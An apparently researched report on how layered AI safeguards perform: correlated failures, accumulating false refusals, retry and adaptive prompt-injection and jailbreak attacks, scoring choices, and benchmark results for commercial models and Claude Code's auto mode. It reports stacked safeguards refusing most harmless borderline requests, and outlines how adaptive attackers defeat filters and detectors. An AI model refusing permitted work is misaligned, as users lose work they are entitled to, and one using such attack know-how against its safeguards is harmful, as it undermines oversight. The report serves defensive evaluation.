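Out of 1,000 attacks, 400 get past the first layer. A second layer that usually misses 35 percent of attacks would miss 140 of those if it were independent of the first, but the correlated one misses about 257, or 64 percent. Its miss rate rises because the attacks that reach it are the ones it is bad at catching.

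The two layers together are still better than either alone, unless every attack that gets past the better layer also gets past the weaker one. In that worst case, 35 percent of attacks get through, and the weaker layer adds no protection.

Layers can fail together even if they work in different ways. Suppose half of all attacks are crude and half are subtle, and each of two layers misses 10 percent of the crude ones and 70 percent of the subtle ones. Each layer then misses 40 percent overall, so multiplying the two rates predicts that 16 percent of attacks get past both. But even if the layers fail independently within each group, 1 percent of the crude attacks and 49 percent of the subtle ones get past both, which is 25 percent of all attacks.

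Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. People with similar training had made similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of the task.

### Seven safeguards and three measurements

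In August 2026, Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed tested the assumption directly in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, and attacked it with 100 harmful requests:

- a guard model with 8 billion parameters
- two probes that read Vicuna's internal state, one at an early layer and one in the middle
- a filter for text that Vicuna finds improbable
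- a filter for unusual tokens
- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- a method that runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and goes with the majority of the responses

The researchers used an automated attack that adapted its prompts to each safeguard, and they repeated every attack three times. They measured three things that are easy to confuse.

| Quantity | How they measured it |
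|---|---|
| Same requests vulnerable | Attack each safeguard separately, then compare which of the 100 requests got through |
| Same inputs failing | Show every safeguard the same prompts, then compare which prompts got through |
| Assembled stack failing | Attack all the safeguards working together |

Two safeguards can be vulnerable on the same request without failing on the same input. The guard model might block a wording that gets past the filter, and vice versa. The formula above applies only to results from testing both safeguards on the same inputs. Even those results don't predict how well the combined safeguards will work, because some layers change the prompt that later layers see, and an attacker can look for a single wording that gets past all of them.

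Among the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model, the correlations ran from 0.49 to 0.65, so the safeguards' failures were far from independent. But Alotaibi and Ahmed couldn't attribute this to similarities between the safeguards, because two runs of the same attack on Vicuna with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62. No pair exceeded that baseline by more than 0.026, and the three estimates of the baseline differed by up to 0.094. Much of the correlation arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. Accounting for how readily the unprotected model answered each request removed 71 percent of the average correlation.

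The guard model's correlations with the other safeguards were close to zero, but it blocked nearly everything, which left few failures to compare. The low correlations therefore don't show that it works unusually well in combination with them.

On the same 800 prompts, the improbable-text filter and the early probe had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked any. Four of the seven safeguards left Vicuna's own answer in place at least 770 times. The guard model blocked 786 prompts.

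All seven layers together let through 2.3 percent of attacks, compared with 3 percent for the guard model alone, a difference that chance could easily explain. Without the guard model, the other six together let through 57 percent, compared with 65 percent for the best of those six alone.

Those six safeguards' separate attack success rates can't be multiplied to predict their combined rate, because each already includes Vicuna's own refusals. Even with no safeguards, attacks succeeded only 74 percent of the time. Multiplying the six rates, which were all between 65 and 75 percent, counts those refusals six times and predicts a combined rate of about 14 percent.

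Alotaibi and Ahmed made a more careful prediction by counting the requests on which all six safeguards had failed separately, which gave 47 percent. They attribute the gap between 47 and 57 percent to interactions between the layers. Some of the gap is probably due to chance, because the attack doesn't succeed on the same requests every time. According to the formula, if two runs without safeguards each succeed on 74 percent of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, both succeed on only about 67 percent. Requiring success in six separate runs therefore makes a stack look stronger than it is.

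The guard model provided almost all the protection, but how much it helped depended on the attack. It cut the original attack's success rate from 74 to 3 percent. Another attack, in which a language model rewrote the requests, succeeded 22 percent of the time with no safeguards and 19 percent with the guard model, so the guard model seems to have made little difference to it, although that attack made only about a thirtieth as many attempts. Any stack that relies on one strong layer is similarly vulnerable to attacks which that layer doesn't stop.

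### How far the study applies to current products

The main limitation is the age and size of the models. The researchers repeated the tests on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, which both date from 2023 and have 7 billion parameters. Current commercial models are far more capable and have had much more safety training. The study also covers only single-message jailbreaks, so it provides no correlation that a company could use for its own product, and no evidence about prompt injection.

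Five of the seven safeguards had no detectable effect on the main attack, so the experiment is also a poor test of how layers combine when several of them work well, which is when multiplication would matter most.

This problem remains with a stronger model. Llama 2 resisted about 85 percent of attacks by itself, which left so few successes that the baseline correlation varied from 0.17 to 0.50 between pairs of runs. The better the protection, the more attacks researchers need to tell whether its layers fail together. One earlier result also held for Llama 2. Without the guard model, the assembled stack let through 6.3 percent of attacks, compared with the 1.3 percent predicted from the separate tests.

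The grading was uncertain too. One of the researchers checked a sample of 618 answers and agreed with the automatic grader on 79 percent of those it had graded the same way every time, but on only 56 percent of those where its repeated grades had differed. Using the human labels raised some success rates by up to 6 points, but still put no pair of safeguards above the baseline.

### False refusals accumulate

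If any layer can block a request, a harmless request has to get past all of them. When their mistakes are independent, the share of harmless requests that the stack refuses is

$$F = 1 - (1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots(1-f_n),$$

where $f_i$ is the false positive rate of layer $i$. Five layers that each wrongly block 2 percent would together block 9.6 percent. If they all made the same mistakes, the total would stay at 2 percent. Correlation is therefore bad for security but good for usefulness.

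Vicuna alone refused 8 of 100 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones. With a single safeguard added, it refused between 8 and 39, depending on the safeguard. It refused 60 of the requests with at least one of the safeguards, so going by Alotaibi and Ahmed's separate tests, the stack should have refused 60 percent. The stack refused 83 percent, including 23 requests that Vicuna had not refused with any single safeguard. Two of the safeguards change how the model answers, and together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. The stack also refused 398 of another 400 harmless prompts, taken from a benchmark for excessive refusals. It would presumably refuse a smaller share of ordinary requests than of these borderline ones.

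Agents can fail at harmless tasks for similar reasons. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 65 combinations of one to four defences against indirect injection on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With no defences, the agent completed 80 percent of harmless tasks, and 13.3 percent of attacks succeeded.

| Defences | Harmless tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13.3% |
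| Text markers and tool restriction | 77.5% | 0.4% |
| Text markers and a cleaner for tool results | 57.5% | 2.9% |
| An action checker and another cleaner | 50% | 0% |
| The last two pairs combined | 5% | 0% |

The four-layer stack stopped every attack but also prevented nearly all harmless tasks from being completed. The researchers traced 30 of its 38 failures on these tasks to interactions between the layers. For example, one layer could remove information that the next needed to approve an action, or add markers that corrupted a file's identifier. Fixing these interactions raised task completion from 5 to 35 percent without letting any attacks through. When attackers adapted to the defences, they succeeded 8 percent of the time against the four-layer stack. They had the same success rate against the combination of text markers and tool restriction, which completed far more tasks.

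The side effects of defences don't always accumulate when they are stacked. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences against poisoned memories on harmless conversations. Stacking them used 4.5 percent more tokens and caused no detectable loss of accuracy. But two of the four never blocked anything, and a third blocked only 0.4 percent of messages, so there were few side effects to accumulate.

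Designers can also keep refusals from adding up by having one layer refer suspicious cases to another. In the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude, the first check takes little compute and can raise many false alarms because it never refuses anything itself. But an attack that the first check misses never reaches the second, so the first check has to be sensitive.

### Correlated layers and different kinds of layers

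Correlation between layers reduces the benefit of adding a second one, but the second still helps if it catches any attacks the first misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed make the same point, and other tests support layering more strongly than theirs. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) compared 15 defences against 19 attacks and found that well-chosen combinations made models substantially safer with little loss of usefulness. When Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues put three layers around a customer-support chatbot, 11.3 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with about 17 percent expected if the layers were independent, although the scoring favoured one of the layers.

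The choice of layers matters more than their number. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One check used 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text, and the others used language models as judges.

| Pair of checks | Misses of each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
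|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The formula gives a correlation of about 0.43 between the two judges' misses. Using judges from different companies barely helped. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found the same problem on a different task, where the errors of nine AI judges overlapped so much that the judges were worth only about 2.2 independent votes.

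Even if fixed rules and a judge miss different attacks, the rules can still miss too many. The default rules missed 53 percent of a set of actions involving cloud systems and other areas they didn't cover. Yang then added rules for cloud systems, which cut the rule layer's overall misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. Testing a layer alone can therefore give a misleading idea of what it adds to a stack. Yang also didn't establish that rules and judges fail independently. Their failures overlapped much more on actions collected by another team, where every check missed most cases. None of the attacks were adapted to the checks, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

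Neither Yang nor Alotaibi and Ahmed tested permissions tied to the task, but there is good reason to expect these to fail on different attacks from the other layers. Filters, guard models and judges all have to recognize something suspicious, so a subtle attack is hard for all of them. Permissions don't depend on recognizing an attack. They fail when the attacker wants an action that the task allows, such as sending a message when the user has asked for a reply, even if the attack is easy to recognize.

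## What do tests of safeguards leave out?

A company that combines several layers of safeguards usually sums up the result in one number, such as 14 percent of attacks succeeding. That number normally comes from trying each attack on a fixed list once and judging each result as a success or a failure. Real attackers can try again, change their approach and use partial answers.

### Trying again

If every attempt has a 14 percent chance of success, regardless of earlier failures, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1 - (1 - 0.14)^K$. That is 53 percent for 5 attempts, 78 percent for 10 and 95 percent for 20.

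Real attempts are rarely independent in this way. Some requests get past a safeguard much more easily than others, and a test's 14 percent is an average across them. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats each request as having its own unknown chance of success. The table shows three invented sets of requests that would each produce 14 percent in a test with one try per request.

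| | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 14% chance | 14% | 53% | 78% | 95% |
| A fifth have a 50% chance, the rest 5% | 14% | 37% | 52% | 71% |
| 14% always succeed, the rest never do | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% |

The easy requests succeed in the first few attempts, leaving the hard ones for later. So if the attacker only repeats the same attack, the formula gives the worst case.

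In November 2026 Aljumaily and colleagues estimated the size of this effect on small open models. They asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters to summarize a text that contained an injected command. The most effective wording worked about half the time. They calculated that, at that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 99.6 percent of the time. An attacker who kept resending one prompt would succeed 93.6 percent of the time, because some prompts worked better than others.

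Differences between tasks mattered much more. In a separate test with 13 tasks, the researchers protected the same model with text markers and a detector. The best attack worked 21 percent of the time on the first attempt. If all the tasks had been equally vulnerable, ten attempts would have raised that to about 91 percent, but calculating each task separately gave 38 percent. With a larger model and careful checks on its tool requests, the rate was 23 percent after both one attempt and ten, because the attack always worked on 3 of the tasks and never on the rest. The ten-attempt figures assume that attempts within each task are independent, so the gap between 91 and 38 percent comes entirely from differences between tasks. All these estimates are rough because the test had only 13 tasks.

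That is reassuring only if the attacker needs to succeed at one particular task. An attacker who tries 20 different tasks once each, picked at random from a large set, has a 95 percent chance of at least one success in every row of the table. An attacker who sends the same injection to many companies is in roughly the same position.

Repetition can also get answers to requests that a model refuses the first time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model. With one try each, none succeeded. They then asked for 100 answers to each request at the software's ordinary randomness setting. A judge model found at least one harmful answer for 50 percent of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues had found something similar, but with the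 randomness turned up.

The number of tries can change which attack looks stronger. On another small model, Vicuna-7B, Nguyen and colleagues found that repeatedly rewording a request succeeded 64 percent of the time and a science-fiction story 32 percent. The rewording attack could get up to 25 answers from the model and was scored on the best of its five final answers, while the story got only one answer. When both were limited to five answers, the story succeeded 66 percent of the time and the rewording attack 16 percent. The rewording attack also had fewer starting points in the second test, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

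*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as jailbroken only if every one of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 14 percent chance of success, an attack would pass about one in 19,000 five-attempt tests. This standard measures whether an attack is reliable, which matters to someone who wants to repeat a published result. It would be a poor measure of a safeguard that protects a password, because a single successful attempt could reveal the password.

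Attack success rates also leave out what failed attempts can cost an attacker, such as a suspended account.

### Changing the attack

"Adaptive" can mean that attackers know which defence they face, or that they revise the attack after watching it fail. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first defence-adaptive and the second iterative-adaptive, because a test can include one without the other.

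*BrowseSafe++*, from October 2026, shows how much more often injections can succeed when they are revised. The researchers gave an agent 1,024 tasks that involved reading a web page containing an injection. Most of the injections came from real websites. After each failure, other models analyzed what went wrong and revised the injection, for up to 64 attempts per task. The agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, first without a detector and then with one that replaced suspicious pages with a notice. The detector blocked 94.5 percent of the pages containing the original injections.

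| | Success on first attempt | Within 8 attempts | Within 64 attempts | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 4.0% | 78.9% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| With detector | 1.4% | 60.4% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

The detector cut first-attempt success from 4.0 to 1.4 percent. If it had blocked 94.5 percent of attacks at random, success would have fallen to about 0.2 percent. The difference is only about a dozen tasks, so chance may have contributed. The injections that get past a detector may also be the ones that work best, and blocking a page can help an attacker whose goal is to disrupt the task.

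At 1.4 percent per attempt, repeating the original attacks eight times would have succeeded on at most about 10 percent of tasks, but revising them raised the figure to 60 percent. The formula for independent attempts therefore overestimates how often repeating a fixed attack works, and it can badly underestimate the success of an attacker who learns from failure.

The detector still slowed the attacks, raising the average number of attempts per task from about 10 to 17, with each unsuccessful task counted as 64 attempts. It protected better when the attacker wanted the agent to change something, such as a file, than when a misleading answer was enough. For attacks aimed at such changes, the success rate within 64 attempts fell from 82 to 67 percent. In 182 of the 194 that succeeded against the guarded agent, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything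 wrong.

The simulated attacker had advantages that many real ones lack. It received detailed feedback on each failure and could restart the same task 64 times. Someone who plants text on a website usually can't watch a stranger's agent read it, but can often get the same product and practise on it. The 84 percent figure is therefore a better guide to a well-prepared attacker than to an average one. Across the seven unguarded agents in the study, the injections taken mostly from real websites succeeded on only 0.5 to 4 percent of tasks at the first attempt, and on 31 to 95 percent after revision.

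Other defences have done much worse against adaptive attacks than their original tests suggested. According to Aljumaily and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues got past 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although the attack success rates first reported for most of them were near zero. In *STACK*, a 2025 study from the research group FAR.AI, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues raised the attack success rate against a research pipeline from 0 to 71 percent by attacking it in stages. But some defences, such as Chen and colleagues' SecPO training method, have held up much better.

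### The case for filters

Many jailbreak studies test a model without the filters that would surround it in a product. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that this exaggerates the danger. They tested ten attacks and seven models with six filters, most of which checked both the request and the answer. Nearly every technique could be detected by at least one of the filters.

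That isn't hard when one of the six filters, Prompt-Guard, flagged every harmless request that the researchers used to measure false positives. The results for other filters are more convincing. On requests without a jailbreak, Llama Guard flagged 96 percent of the harmful ones and 6 percent of harmless ones on similar topics. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 flagged 99 percent of the harmful requests and 14 percent of the harmless ones.

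Xin and colleagues also found that avoiding detection tends to weaken an attack. On the open model Mistral-7B, three attacks succeeded at least 98 percent of the time without a filter, but the Llama Guard filter missed at most 13 percent of their prompts and answers. It missed 26 percent for another attack, the highest rate of any, but that attack succeeded only 67 percent of the time unfiltered. Disguising a request can also make the model's answers worse. Anthropic found that two disguises sharply lowered Claude Opus 4's score on science questions.

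Most of these attacks were not designed to avoid the filters. In a smaller test, the researchers compared an ordinary version of one attack with a version adapted to OpenAI's moderation filter. Without the filter, the attack succeeded 97.6 percent of the time. With it, the ordinary version succeeded 28.4 percent of the time and the adapted version 88.3 percent.

Xin and colleagues point out that the adapted attack still succeeded less often than an attack with no filter, and that it needed an average of 3.4 rounds of revision instead of 2.0. But the filter lowered the adapted attack's success rate by only 9 percentage points, compared with 69 for the ordinary attack. The *BrowseSafe++* detector also lowered success by about 9 points after 64 attempts. A filter may stop most people who copy a known jailbreak but give little protection against someone willing to work around it.

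### Half an answer

Yes-or-no scoring has to count a partial answer as either a successful attack or a failed one. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, February 2026) shows how much this can matter. Its "Four-Checkpoint Framework" sorts safeguards by whether they check the request or the answer, and whether they look at wording or purpose. The researchers ran 3,312 tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a judge model graded each answer on four levels. A full refusal scored 0, a refusal that still revealed some details scored one third, an answer with most of the requested information scored two thirds, and a complete answer scored 1.

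Counting only complete answers gave a success rate of 22.6 percent. Averaging the scores gave 52.7 percent. The second number measures average severity, so it doesn't mean that more than half of the attacks succeeded. The published breakdown implies roughly these results for the same set of answers:

| What the score counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Only complete answers | 23% |
| Average severity | 53% |
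| Answers with most or all of the information | 64% |
| Everything except full refusals | 71% |

The choice of scoring method also affects how much a safeguard appears to reduce the success rate. Suppose that before a company adds a safeguard, 75 out of 100 attacks get complete answers and 25 get full refusals. Afterwards, 14 get complete answers and 61 get most of the information. If only complete answers count, the success rate falls from 75 to 14 percent. On the weighted scale, it falls from 75 to about 55 percent, because each of the 61 partial answers counts as two thirds of a success.

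The equal steps between levels in the weighted figure are arbitrary, since half a password may be useless while half a set of instructions may be enough. The judge was given the category of harm but not the original request, so it couldn't check directly whether an answer supplied what the user had asked for. Its judgments matched a manual check on 91 of 100 answers. Some requests were about recognizing or investigating crimes, and a security team could have a good use for details that the judge counted as leaks.

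Loose scoring can also greatly exaggerate success. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages that safety training covers poorly, then scored the results from three models in three ways. A check for refusal phrases counted 96 percent as successes, a trained classifier 62.7 percent, and a judge model that looked for specific and convincing answers 2.7 percent. The researchers reviewed 50 answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The judge model was not always stricter than the classifier. It put the success rate of the science-fiction attack at 37.3 percent, while the classifier put it at 0 percent. Scores for written answers are therefore hard to interpret unless people have checked a sample of the answers.

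### Many copies of the same attack

Duplicate attacks can push a test's attack success rate up or down, and they always make the test look more thorough than it was. The 720 failed attempts against Claude Code, for example, came from 72 scenarios. Suppose 900 of a test's 1,000 attacks are rewordings of one trick, which the safeguard blocks every time, and the other 100 use ten different tricks, which all succeed. The attack success rate is 10 percent, even though ten of the eleven tricks work. If the safeguard had failed on the repeated trick and blocked the rest, the rate would have been 90 percent, even though only one trick worked.

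Automated attack tools easily produce duplicates because they are rewarded for every success and so tend to reuse whatever works. A study by He and colleagues ran two such tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on three new kinds of attack.

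Training on PISmith's collection, the larger of the two, produced the weaker defence. Under the most successful of the new attacks, the model trained on it failed on 19 of 40 tasks (47.5 percent), while the model trained on RL-Hammer's collection failed on 11 (27.5 percent). With only 40 tasks, chance could explain the difference, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. They attribute it partly to repetition. Both tools are designed to encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording, so a reworded version of an old trick can count as new.

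He and colleagues built a tool that gives an extra reward when a successful attack uses a new technique. According to Zorz, static attacks succeeded less than half a percent of the time on average against two small models trained with the tool. Attackers who revised their attacks over around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10 percent of the 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen because simple attacks already worked on them. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 65 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 62 percent for the original, so it hadn't become safer by abandoning tasks.

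This experiment was about training, but the problem applies to tests too. A test can include many attacks and still look for only a few different weaknesses. Counting techniques is harder than counting prompts, since someone has to decide when two attacks use the same technique, but it gives a better idea of what the test covered.

A test's mix of techniques can also differ from the mix attackers use. In *BrowseSafe++*, 9,672 of the 38,675 injected pages used what the researchers call role manipulation, and only 17 used encoding. A test that gives every technique equal weight would make encoding look far more common than it was in these pages. But the collection may undercount encoding, because the researchers found candidate pages mainly with a classifier and a list of suspicious patterns, both of which may miss encoded text.

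Test sets also go out of date. The same researchers had seen 481 combinations of technique, position on the page and goal by the end of 2025, and 614 by late September 2026. A safeguard that did well on the 2025 attacks would need another test on the new ones.

### What a report should state

Nguyen and colleagues recommend that studies publish much of the following. For a claimed reduction in attack success, a trustworthy report should state:

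- which models and safeguards the testers used, with their versions and settings, and the success rate without the safeguards under the same conditions
- what counted as a success, who or what judged it, and how well those judgements matched people's
- whether the rate is a share of attempts or of goals reached at least once, and how many attempts each goal allowed
- what the attackers knew about the safeguards, and whether they could revise an attack after it failed
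- how many different techniques the attacks used, with a result for each
- whether the developers had used the same attacks, or rewordings of them, to build the safeguards
- how much the result varied when the testers repeated the whole test, with a margin of error
- how many harmless requests the safeguards blocked, and how much ordinary work the system still completed

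## How well do the safeguards of current commercial models hold?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish system cards or model cards, documents that describe how they built and tested their models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards include attack success rates. Outsiders can compare these rates with the results of independent tests, which is important because a developer chooses the attacks in its own tests and may have trained the model on similar ones.

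### OpenAI's scores for GPT-6

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers Astra, released on 3 September, and two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI added on 22 September. Its two main injection tests use GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained. One tests direct injection by users, and the other tests indirect injection through content an agent reads. The score is the average share of attacks that the model withstood.

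Astra withstood 99.99 percent of direct attacks and 99.79 percent of indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives GPT-6 Sol's scores as 99.99 and 97.13 percent. Cross took the indirect score from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's card. At these rates, Sol failed on about one direct attack in 10,000 and about one indirect attack in 35.

The second-hand figures may be wrong. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives failure rates for indirect prompt injection of 3.77 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Cross gives GPT-6 Luna a score of 95.80 percent, or a failure rate of 4.20 percent, which would make it worse than its predecessor. But OpenAI describes both new models as substantial improvements.

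OpenAI also had Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, run 1,810 attacks from its own collection. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, averaged over the attackers' goals, was 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 percent for Astra.

Astra did better than its predecessor in both tests. Its failure rate was lower by a factor of 18 in OpenAI's test, at 0.21 percent compared with 3.77, but only by a factor of about three in Gray Swan's. The 15 attempts allowed in Gray Swan's test don't explain Astra's result there. At an average rate of 0.21 percent per attempt, 15 attempts would succeed at least once in at most about 3 percent of cases. Gray Swan's attacks must therefore have worked better on Astra than GPT-Red's did. A likely reason is that OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra as well as to test it.

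### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios where the model operated a web browser. In Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Astra's rate was much higher, at 8.5 percent, but Anthropic and OpenAI may have used different sets of Gray Swan's attacks.

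Results for a single model can also vary greatly with the task. VentureBeat compared figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6 percent without them and 57.1 percent with them. Opus 4.6 is several versions old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models, but a coding score is still a poor guide for a company choosing a model for screen-based work.

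For Gemini 4, the most useful figures come from an outside test. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* adds injections to realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attackers' goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. PromptArmor tested 22 models, including these:

| | Attack success | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
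| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 51.4% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The order of the top five is uncertain because most of their margins of error overlap. The published rates all fit 210 runs per model, which would mean Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4 percent is only five successful attacks. The true margins are probably wider, because PromptArmor appears to have run each test case five times, and repeating a case provides less information than testing a new one.

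The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, and so are some of the changes between versions. The rate fell from 33.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6 percent for Astra, a drop closer to the one in Gray Swan's test than to the one in OpenAI's. The rate for xAI's Grok fell from 91.4 percent in version 4.5 to 33.3 percent in version 4.7.

PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has an interest in finding models vulnerable. It based its attacks on ones its researchers had found in the real world, and it presents the high success rates as a strength of the benchmark. This helps explain why Opus 5 withstood every attack in Anthropic's browser test but failed in a tenth of PromptArmor's cases. Neither figure is the chance that a particular company will be breached, which also depends on how often attackers target it and what its agents are allowed to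 do.

### Claude Code's auto mode

From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on most plans. In this mode, classifiers replace many of the permission prompts. Willison (2026) reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that Cat Wu of Anthropic had said shortly before the change that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack".

Anthropic published two tests in support of auto mode. One compared it with human reviewers. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary permission prompt. Only 13.6 percent of them refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89 percent of these commands. The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that auto mode is a better check than a typical user.

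In a commissioned injection test by Trajectory Labs, attacks on Opus 5 had a success rate of 0.00 percent over 72 scenarios, each run ten times. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios beforehand, so it could not have trained on them. Willison wanted more independent confirmation before accepting that the company had solved the problem.

On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) reports that the main version succeeded in three of five runs, and that two configurations of another version succeeded in three of five and four of five. The widely quoted success rate of 60 to 80 percent comes from these runs. Rehberger cautioned that the samples were small and didn't give a general success rate. With three successes in five runs, the 95 percent confidence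 interval is roughly 23 to 88 percent.

Both results can be correct, because Trajectory Labs measured how often a fixed set of attacks succeeded, while Rehberger measured how reliably one targeted attack worked after he had developed it. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, therefore reads the 0.00 percent as evidence that Claude Code resisted those 72 attacks, not that it is safe against others.

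An average success rate can hide an attack that usually works. If Trajectory Labs had included Rehberger's attack as a 73rd scenario and it had succeeded in seven of its ten runs, the overall success rate would have been 7 out of 730, or about 1 percent. Most readers would consider that a good score, even though anyone who knew the attack could expect it to work most of the time.

Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that auto mode made things worse in a few runs by preventing the agent from stopping harmful code that was already running. Heaton reports that Rehberger advises running the agent where it can't do damage and watching what it does. These precautions would limit the harm from attacks that tests had not covered.

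### The price of a jailbreak

The research nonprofit FAR.AI has compared several companies' models using the same jailbreak attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

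*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, which the researchers finished in July. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random from known components, and an experienced tester put together another 500. The researchers first ran the attacks on small samples of requests, dropped the weaker ones, and ran the rest on larger samples, up to the full set of 360 requests.

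| | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools and picks attacks at random. They are useful for comparing models, but a skilled attacker could spend much less to jailbreak the weaker two. For Grok 4.5, about 6 percent of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77 percent of the expert's attacks.

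The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random attacks, which suggests that fewer than about one in 300 such attacks would be universal. An attacker should therefore expect to pay for at least about 300 tries. The limit would have been higher if FAR.AI had tested more attacks and still found none. The true cost could be far above $14,000, and there may be no universal jailbreak of this kind.

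Timm and colleagues tested the four models under almost identical conditions, but in the first round they ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting and Grok and Gemini at high. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference should have favoured Grok and Gemini.

The automatic scoring probably made all four models look somewhat safer than they were. Checked against 600 human labels, it missed 23.6 percent of real successes and wrongly counted 2.3 percent of failures as successes. If it missed successes at that rate for every attack, an attack that always worked would score about 76 percent, barely above the threshold for a universal jailbreak, and one that worked 90 percent of the time would fall below the threshold, at about 69 percent. The totals for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. A near-universal attack on Claude or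 GPT could also have gone uncounted, though attacks on earlier versions of those models rarely succeeded in FAR.AI's preliminary tests.

The tests also covered only static attacks, with follow-up messages fixed in advance. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which can work better against well-defended models. It describes its standard as a minimum. A model that fails can be jailbroken with methods that competitors already block, but passing does not rule out vulnerability to other methods.

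Another outside ranking, *AI Insights August 2026* from the security company F5, also put Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last among the models F5 had tested.

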